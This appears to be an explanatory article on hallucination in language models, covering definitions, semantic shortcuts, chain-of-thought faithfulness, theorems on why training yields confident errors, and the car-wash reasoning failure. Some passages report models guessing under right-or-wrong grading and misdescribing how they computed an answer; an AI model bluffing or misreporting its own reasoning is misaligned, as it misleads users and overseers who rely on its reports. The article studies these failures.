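# Hallucination in Language Models: Faithful Reasoning and Semantic Shortcuts

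## What are hallucinations, faithful reasoning and semantic shortcuts?

A language model is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It may answer a question fluently but incorrectly, which researchers call a hallucination. One cause is that the model never learned the relevant fact. Another is the semantic shortcut, in which the model answers from an association between words or entities instead of following the steps the question requires. Shortcuts are hard to study because they often produce the right answer. For example, a model that answers "Shakespeare" whenever a question mentions "Hamlet" will often be correct, even if it ignores the rest of the question.

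### How a model comes to write an answer

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar and many facts this way, but it also learns mistakes because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, the text inevitably includes errors and half-truths. In post-training, developers train the model further on example dialogues and on judgements of its replies, until it answers questions instead of just continuing the text. It may also learn abstention, or declining to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know".

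Many models also write a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes two common ways to get one, which are to show the model some worked examples or just to add "Let's think step by step". Suppose a model is asked how many blue golf balls a juggler has if half of his 16 balls are golf balls and half of the golf balls are blue. It writes 16 / 2 = 8, then 8 / 2 = 4, and answers 4. The model produces one token at a time and takes in everything written so far, so the 8 is available when it works out the 4.

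Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. In the version that DeepSeek-R1 popularized, the reward comes from a simple automatic check of the outcome. This check does not cover how the model reached that outcome, and nothing else in the setup forces the answer to depend on the written steps.

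### What counts as a hallucination

A workable broad definition of a hallucination is a fluent output that is false, or that neither the prompt nor the available evidence supports. This definition covers different kinds of failure that are worth distinguishing.

A model can contradict its prompt. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. A model can also contradict facts about the world without a source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. A claim can also be unsupported without being false. Summarisation researchers,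 at least, count it as a failure when a summary adds a correct detail that is absent from the article. The literature calls contradiction of the input "intrinsic" hallucination and uses "extrinsic" for claims that the input can neither confirm nor refute.

These usages conflict partly because the field's tasks changed. In machine translation, a hallucination was a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers still judged outputs against the source, but once people began asking chatbots open questions, the standard became facts about the world. Liu and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a prompt stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might call it true.

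Their remedy is to have every evaluation specify a reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for which source takes precedence when two conflict. A truth function then marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition lets some unsupported claims through. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model has a document saying that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital, but it still gives a capital and a population of two million. The capital is marked false and the population only unknown, so the population figure on its own would not count as a hallucination. It does count under the broad definition, which seems better for a reader who cannot see that the figure is unsupported.

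Other researchers define hallucination without reference to real-world truth. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and assesses extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data. By this definition, a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures.

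Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors, which would exclude "I'm not sure, but maybe Murakami". They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 authors they surveyed thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty.

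Kim and colleagues then sort the confident errors by rewording the question and asking it again. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer, and a confabulation if none does. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer two, although they know the ark was Noah's. A related error is the knowledge-deployment failure, in which the model gets a question wrong even though it gives the needed facts correctly when asked for them separately.

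Semantic illusions and semantic shortcuts are different, despite their similar names. When a model answers a question wrongly, rewording the question can show that the model could have given the correct answer, but not how it reached the wrong one. This test also doesn't apply to answers that were right the first time.

### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

The concern that models may reach right answers for the wrong reasons is older than today's chatbots. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by using the grammar, or by following a simpler rule of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The simpler rule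 would also give a yes for "The judge paid the actor", which doesn't follow.

The training data did little to push models beyond this rule, since McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fitted it and only 261 that went against it. They built a test set, HANS, with many cases where this rule and two narrower ones fail, and ran four models on it, including BERT, then a leading system. All four had scored well on the ordinary test. Where the rules gave the wrong answer, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. A model that found the sentences hard would score near 50%, so scores this far below it point to a systematic rule.

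In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures across machine learning had this form. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, because it had learned to rely on the grass. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays from familiar hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, in some cases from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. They also recounted an anecdote about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

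In their toy experiment, a network is trained to separate stars from moons using pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learns to use position rather than shape. No number of new pictures with the same layout can reveal this, because classifying by shape and classifying by position give the same answer on every one. Revealing it takes a picture that breaks the link between shape and position, such as a star at the top left.

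### The same answer by two routes

In a language model, the cue for a semantic shortcut is usually a name. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the EUREQA benchmark around this problem in *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*. They asked ChatGPT for a person who produced the film *Gardener of Eden* and also appeared in *J. Edgar*. The proper procedure is to find the first film's producers and the second film's cast, then look for the overlap. ChatGPT correctly answered Leonardo DiCaprio, but it also almost always produced his name when given only the two titles and the word "actor", with no question. This shows that ChatGPT hardly needed the question, although it does not prove that ChatGPT ignored the question when it had one.

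The opposite of a shortcut is faithful reasoning: reaching an answer through the facts and constraints that support it. An invented pair of questions, with no experiment behind it, shows how to pull the two apart. Suppose that someone puts both to a model closed-book, meaning without documents or search:

- Who wrote the play whose main character is Hamlet?
- Who wrote the play in which Rosencrantz and Guildenstern are the main characters and Hamlet a minor one?

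Both are multi-hop questions, which require linking two or more facts in sequence. Here, a model must identify the play from its characters, then the author from the play. On the Hamlet question, a model that follows these steps answers Shakespeare, and so does one that merely associates "Hamlet" with "Shakespeare". On the Rosencrantz question, the association still yields Shakespeare because all three names come from *Hamlet*, but following the steps leads to *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* and its author, Tom Stoppard.

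| | Path followed | Shortcut taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Hamlet question: finds the play, then its author, Shakespeare | Hamlet question: "Hamlet" brings up "Shakespeare" |
| **Wrong answer** | Rosencrantz question: finds the right play, but has its author stored as Harold Pinter | Rosencrantz question: "Hamlet" brings up "Shakespeare" |

An accuracy score shows whether answers are right, which is the difference between the rows, but not whether the model reasoned faithfully or used a shortcut, which is the difference between the columns. Both cells in the top row count as correct, so a model that responds to a single word could get a perfect score on a benchmark made of questions like the Hamlet one. Both cells in the bottom row count as incorrect, although the errors need different fixes. The Pinter answer follows a sound procedure but gets a fact wrong at the end, so correcting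 that fact would fix it. Better facts would do little for a model that already associates Stoppard with his play and still answers Shakespeare.

Even the Rosencrantz question is weaker evidence than it looks. A model could answer "Stoppard" by association, because his name often appears near those of Rosencrantz and Guildenstern, or answer "Shakespeare" because its training data didn't include Stoppard's play. A tester would have to check that the model has learned the relevant facts, and ask many questions in which the familiar association leads to the wrong answer.

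The two columns can also overlap within one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model used a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct association. To test the two-step route, they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and the output changed to Sacramento. The method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published their successes, so the case shows that such mixtures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are. It also suggests that the difference between a path and a shortcut is one of degree.

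### Two meanings of "faithful"

Faithful reasoning concerns how the model reached its answer. Much of the literature instead uses "faithful" to mean that the written reasoning describes what determined the answer, which we call chain-of-thought faithfulness. A model's reasoning can have either property without the other.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a model that uses a sound method but misreports it. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies this case under "latent shortcuts" because part of the computation works like a lookup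 table. It is hardly a semantic shortcut, though, since the result depends on both numbers in the question.

Conversely, a chain of thought may accurately describe how a model reached an answer that no relevant fact supports, such as "a Stanford professor says C, so C". *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers. Of the 10,276 responses that switched to the hinted answer, 69.7% acknowledged the hint.

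Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if the answer depends on its steps and the text leaves out no important cause. They prefer sound logic but do not strictly require it, because a model can reason incorrectly, and an accurate report of that reasoning would include the errors.

Other papers do require faithful reasoning to be correct. *FACT-E* (2026) counts a wrong intermediate step as a failure of faithfulness, so an accurate record of a model's mistake would fail. Wang, Yu and colleagues warn in their survey that researchers also confuse both senses with faithfulness to the user's input, which is what the word meant in earlier work on summarisation. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) say that the field has no consensus on a definition, and they formalise two rival ones on a toy problem.

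Their small models learn chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic that wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Under the consistency definition, a chain is faithful only if the written step and the answer are both correct. They acknowledge that this definition cannot distinguish step-by-step work from an explanation added to an answer the model had already settled on. The intervention definition is stricter. It depends on how the model responds to a changed middle step, such as 30 − 19. A model that works step by step then answers 11, because it uses the written step, while one that skips the step still answers 96, which it computes directly from the original problem.

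*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition: information must pass from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and any direct path from prompt to answer is a "shortcut". This is different from a semantic shortcut. A model that answers 96 regardless of what is in the middle step has bypassed its own text, but it may still have done everything the question required by multiplying 2 by 9 and subtracting 19.

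## Why does training produce confident false answers?

Some hallucinations repeat mistakes in the training text. But even a model trained only on true statements should be expected to produce false ones, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. In May 2025 they asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

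One explanation has two parts. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of text, and a model that fits well will make factual claims even when it has no way of knowing whether they are true. Developers then judge the model mostly by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so they have little reason to remove this behavior in post-training.

### Writing a statement and checking one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the easier task of checking one. A model that writes birthdays will write false ones if its training data give it no way to tell them from true ones. The paper formalizes this argument with the Is-It-Valid problem.

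The theory starts with a set of plausible strings, such as every sentence of the form "X's birthday is 8 May". Each string is either valid or an error, and a classifier has to label it as one or the other. Half the test strings come from the distribution behind the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

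A language model can act as this classifier because it assigns a probability to every string. If there are |E| possible errors, the threshold is 1/|E|, which is what each error would get from a model that spread all its output evenly over the errors. Strings with a higher probability count as valid and the rest count as errors. For any base model, meaning one that has only been through pretraining, the result is

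err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model's output is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid test strings that the thresholded model labels wrongly.
- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training distribution does.

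The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting a false string. Errors fill half the test and are all equally likely, so each false string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model generates each accepted string with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up a share b of the training distribution. These add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, at least b − δ of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid strings below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, is errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

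A small invented example illustrates the bound. Suppose the strings are the 365 possible statements of one person's birthday, and the model never saw the right one. The model gives each statement a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all 365. That is correct for the 364 false statements and wrong for the true one, which makes err_iiv 0.5. No statement's probability is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 0.997.

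### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A large δ weakens the bound. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything never errs. Because that reply is rare in the training text, the model's δ is almost 1, and the bound falls to zero or below. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why ordinary pretraining would not produce such a model.

The reason is that pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to string x. Suppose 70% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 60% of the training text does, so that δ is 0.1. Suppose we then multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that, at s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ.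 In this example, lowering s slightly would reduce the loss. Whenever δ is not zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, and training should make that change if the model is flexible enough.

This is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It checks only one threshold, and a model that has learned nothing and gives every string the same probability passes with δ = 0. The supporting evidence is somewhat indirect, because it comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and choosing between A, B, C and D is very different from writing free text. Those tests found good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

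### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality guarantees a high error rate only if err_iiv is large. For spelling it is small, because a learner can pick up enough patterns to reject "Greatings". Birthdays follow no such patterns, so knowing a million people's birthdays does not help a learner predict another person's.

Kalai and colleagues model facts like these by picking each question's correct answer at random from the possible answers, independently of the other questions. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". A learner can memorise the answers it sees, so its error rate depends on how often it gets questions whose answers it hasn't seen.

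Nobody can count those directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species so far. The estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20/100, or one in five. The singleton rate, sr, applies this method to training data. It is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N.

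The resulting theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N accounts for random variation in which examples ended up in the training data.

For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005. If the singleton rate is 0.20 and N = 10^8, then 20 million people have a birthday that appears once. The term with N is about 0.015, so the error rate is at least about 0.18 − δ. With N = 10^6, the same term is about 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. With N = 10^5, the term exceeds 0.3, so the bound is negative and places no limit on the error rate. The popular version of the result, that a model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays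 if 20% appear once, is therefore an approximation that requires a large N and a δ close to zero.

The theorem uses singletons, the facts that appear once in the training data, only to estimate how much the model never saw. It does not claim that models get the singletons themselves wrong. The paper describes a learner that nearly reaches the bound even though it memorises every answer in its training data, including singletons. On other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with N = 10^8 its error rate in the birthday example is at most about 0.20.

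That learner also suggests why base models seldom abstain. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a model that matches what people write will rarely produce such statements either, whether or not it has learned the date.

Besides missing facts, err_iiv can come from a model's inability to represent a pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two, so they could not tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" when the sentence had opened with "She" or "He". If the two sentences are equally likely, the theory gives any such model an error rate of at least one half. A more recent example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues also list problems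 that are too hard to compute, such as breaking a secure code, and questions unlike anything in the training data. The general inequality covers all of these sources, but it takes err_iiv as given and does not explain why a particular model fails to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. The second half of the argument explains why it doesn't reduce more.

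Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Under that rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. If one abstains on those 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70, while the second scores 76 on average and gives an average of 24 false answers. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank the guessing model higher.

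Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks prominent on leaderboards or in developers' own reports. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where another language model, called a judge model, scores replies out of ten. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer. Judge models also sometimes accept long wrong answers, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

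This argument about incentives is plausible, particularly for reasoning models, because a reward given only for correct final answers gives a wrong answer the same score as an abstention. However, the paper has no experiment comparing the same model trained under two grading schemes, so it doesn't establish how much hallucination the grading causes.

### Confidence targets

The proposed remedy is to change how the main benchmarks are scored. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a chance c of being right would average c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t) points by answering. This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so a model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the target.

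| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6: answer | 0.8: answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2: answer | 0.6: answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6: abstain | 0.2: answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0: abstain | −1.0: abstain |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering raises the expected score once confidence exceeds two thirds, so a model with 70% confidence would score better on average by answering, even though its instructions are to answer only above 75%.

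Several Indian entrance exams and some hallucination benchmarks penalize wrong answers, as older versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to this practice. The first is to state the target in the question itself. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one each do best under some penalty, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. If the target is stated, a single model can adapt and do well at every setting. The second is to add the targets to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of building another hallucination test that few people look at.

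A tester could then ask the same questions at several targets and check whether the model's errors fall as the target rises. The paper calls this property behavioural calibration and leaves open whether existing models have it. The scheme depends on this property because a penalty helps only if the model can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. For example, a model that is 95% sure of a false birthday will still answer at every target in the table.

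Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. A model that can look things up will have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but whenever a search finds no answer, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing over admitting that it doesn't know.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

If calibrated models must err, hallucination may seem impossible to eliminate. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches that conclusion from the theory of computation instead. The paper treats a model as a program that always produces some output, and the truth as a computable function f with exactly one correct output for each input. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's output differs from f's on at least one input.

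Their proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. They list every model at every stage of training, one per row, and every possible input, one per column. They then construct f so that its output on the first input differs from the first model's, its output on the second input differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If f's output on the nth input instead differs from the outputs of all the first n models, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

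The mathematics is sound, but its notion of truth is a strange one to worry about, because the proof constructs f to defeat the models in the list. Every computable f has some program that reproduces it perfectly. The theorem shows only that no one model gets every possible f right. It also doesn't address how often the failures would occur, and even infinitely many failing inputs can be extremely rare in use. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this middle position in its title.

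Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions from a database, uses a calculator for well-formed sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

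Much of this dispute comes from the definitions. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error unless it is the one correct output, so by their definition the database system hallucinates on nearly everything. Under the broad definition in the previous section, an abstention is not a hallucination, because it makes no false or unsupported claim. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a much less alarming result than their title suggests.

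Nobody would want to use a model like the counterexample, though, so the more useful question is how much a model can say without saying false things. Other theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make that trade-off more precise. They start from Kalai and Vempala's (2024) theorem that calibration leads to hallucination, and ask whether a model could stay truthful by giving up calibration. Their answer depends on "innovation", the probability that a model's output is a statement absent from its training data. A model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the theory assumes that all the training data are true. They prove that, with high probability, a model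 that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Poor calibration therefore helps only if it makes the model stop producing new statements.

Das and Srivastava also show that more data alone won't eliminate hallucination as long as the model still innovates. One version of the Kalai–Vempala bound weakened as the training set grew, so it didn't rule out eliminating hallucination with enough text. Das and Srivastava remove that dependence on training set size.

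The theorem assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption fits birthdays and little else. A model that has learned addition can write 17 + 38 = 55 without ever having seen that sum, and it has much better grounds for 55 than for 56. Where there are rules to learn, users often want a model to produce statements it hasn't seen. The theorem applies to facts that can't be worked out from rules, and for those it is close to common sense. True statements are rare among plausible ones, so a model that picks unseen statements without evidence will mostly pick false ones.

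### Testing the bound on real models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained these models on 10,000 film records drawn with repetition from IMDb. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any that did not match a real record counted as a hallucination.

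As the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This increase fits the theory. The theory is also compatible with the rate stopping near 50%, because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew. But Miao and Kearns treated the bound as a guide rather than checking it strictly, because the exact coefficients varied a lot between models and datasets.

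They then tried to lower hallucination by deliberately making calibration worse. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared once. Late in training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5% of the examples ten times each. The model became overconfident about those biographies, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

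The effect was weaker in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8–10%. These are small, old models trained on very regular facts, and Miao and Kearns warn that the repeated facts may crowd out others when the model writes freely. This could account for much of the gain, because the hallucination rate was measured on whatever the model wrote. A model can lower that rate by writing more often about the people whose biographies it learned best, which in Das and Srivastava's terms may just mean innovating less.

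The study, published in February 2026, is also not a fully independent check. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the two listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

### Errors the bound does not predict

All of this work explains why a model makes up a birthday it never saw, but it explains much less about errors on facts the model did learn. In the arbitrary-facts theory, the learner that nearly reaches the bound correctly answers every question it saw in training, even if it saw the answer only once. Real models are less reliable. They also show knowledge-deployment failures, where they get questions wrong despite having learned the facts needed.

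The theory also cannot explain semantic shortcuts, because it assumes that the answer to each question is drawn independently of the others. Under that assumption, what a model learned about *Hamlet* could not lead it to name the wrong author for *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*.

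## Why do models err on facts they know?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from Gemini and DeepSeek. One reply calls the question "trickier than it sounds" but still recommends walking, and allows for driving only if the user has trouble walking.

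The models probably had the knowledge they needed. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times without further instructions and got no right answers. When the prompt made the model state the situation and the task before recommending anything, the model was right 85% of the time, even though the prompt added no facts about cars or car washes. Telling the model about the user's car and where it was parked raised the score only to 30%.

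So the model can have the relevant fact and still not use it. The usual explanation is that a strong association, here between short distances and walking, outweighs the correct inference.

### The latent key-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this explanation into a mathematical model. A prompt contains keys, which are cues to what kind of problem it poses. Each key calls up a task, such as choosing transport by distance, and the task produces an answer. A key and a task together form a path, and the model's answer to a prompt z is a weighted mixture of what the different paths would produce:

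P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

- **P(k, t | z)** is the weight the model gives to the path with key k and task t.
- **P(y | z; k, t)** is the probability that this path leads to answer y.

The weights start from frequencies in the training text. The prior weight of a path is π(k, t) = π(k) · π(t | k), which is how common the key is multiplied by how often the task occurs with that key.

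This allows two kinds of error. In key-selection bias, the model follows the wrong cue. Hu and colleagues say this explains the car wash error, in which "50 meters" outweighs "car wash" because so much text links short distances with walking. In task-retrieval bias, the model finds the right cue but retrieves the wrong relation. Their hypothetical example asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. The last condition rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because text about special relativity mentions him so often.

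The two are hard to distinguish. Hu and colleagues attribute the Einstein error to a common key, linking relativity to Einstein, that dominates a rarer negated one. That sounds more like the model following the wrong cue.

Their first theorem compares a shortcut path, marked s, with the correct path, marked *:

P(y_s | z) / P(y* | z) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)] · [P(y_s | z; k_s, t_s) / P(y* | z; k*, t*)] ≳ 1

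The sign ≳ means "approximately at least". The first bracket is how many times more common the shortcut path was in training. The second is how much more reliably that path leads to its answer than the correct path leads to the correct answer. Suppose the shortcut path was four times as common and each path gives its own answer 90% of the time. The paths then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the model gives the shortcut answer a probability of 0.72 and the correct answer 0.18.

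The second theorem measures how far such a model is from an ideal predictor. The measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for every answer. If the model prefers the shortcut answer and the ideal predictor prefers the correct one, then

loss ≥ ½ (γ + γ⋆)

Here γ is the model's margin in favour of the shortcut answer, and γ⋆ is the ideal predictor's margin in favour of the correct one. Say the model gives the shortcut answer 0.6 and the correct answer 0.3, while the ideal predictor gives them 0.02 and 0.95. The margins are 0.3 and 0.93, so the loss is at least 0.615. (The bound ignores all other answers. Counting those, the loss in this example is at least 0.65.)

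The second theorem applies whenever a model prefers a wrong answer, whatever the reason, so the claim that training frequency is the cause depends entirely on the first theorem.

### What the first theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions are ordinary simplifications, namely that only two paths matter, that each rarely produces the other's answer, and that the shortcut path is at least as likely to produce its own answer as the correct path is.

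The conclusion depends mostly on a further assumption, that once the two candidates are fixed, nothing else in the prompt changes their relative weight. Hu and colleagues define the shortcut as the path that was more common in training, and if the more common path starts with more weight, the prompt can't reverse that. This comes close to assuming the result, because the puzzle was why the model makes so little use of the words that should determine the answer.

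The proof also has a smaller gap, because it absorbs a ratio of normalising constants into the approximation sign. That ratio can be below 1, so a slight frequency advantage might not be enough for the shortcut to win.

Hu and colleagues defend the assumption as a description of cues that rarely appear together in training. A model that has seldom seen two cues in the same context has had little chance to learn which one matters when they conflict. If it has often seen them together, it may have learned this and may not make the error. This prediction plausibly fits the car wash example, since people have little reason to write down that you need to bring the car. It fits the Einstein and Fermi example less well, because many physics texts mention both.

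They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of any path by up to a factor B. The shortcut's advantage shrinks most when the prompt divides the shortcut's weight by B and multiplies the correct path's weight by B, which reduces the advantage by a factor of B². The shortcut therefore still dominates if it was more than B² times as common as the correct path in training. With B = 3, a shortcut that was 20 times as common keeps an advantage of at least 20/9, or about 2.2, but one that was 5 times as common may lose its advantage. This version also allows for multiple shortcuts and multiple correct paths.

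The weaker version is much easier to believe, but it makes no definite prediction without values for B and the frequencies. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the relevant training frequencies or observe the path weights, because the models they tested and the training data are black boxes. They found many knowledge-deployment failures with their benchmark, TrapQA, which fit the theory but could have other causes.

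### Does the prompt shift the balance?

Li and colleagues tested something close to the disputed assumption. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

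In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance for both errands, even though the car wash requires the car at any distance. The two curves had similar shapes, but the car-wash curve was lower. The average gap corresponds to cutting the odds of walking by a factor of about 7 in one model and about 24,000 in another. Even so, six of the seven preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

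The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference also varied with distance, and it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer.

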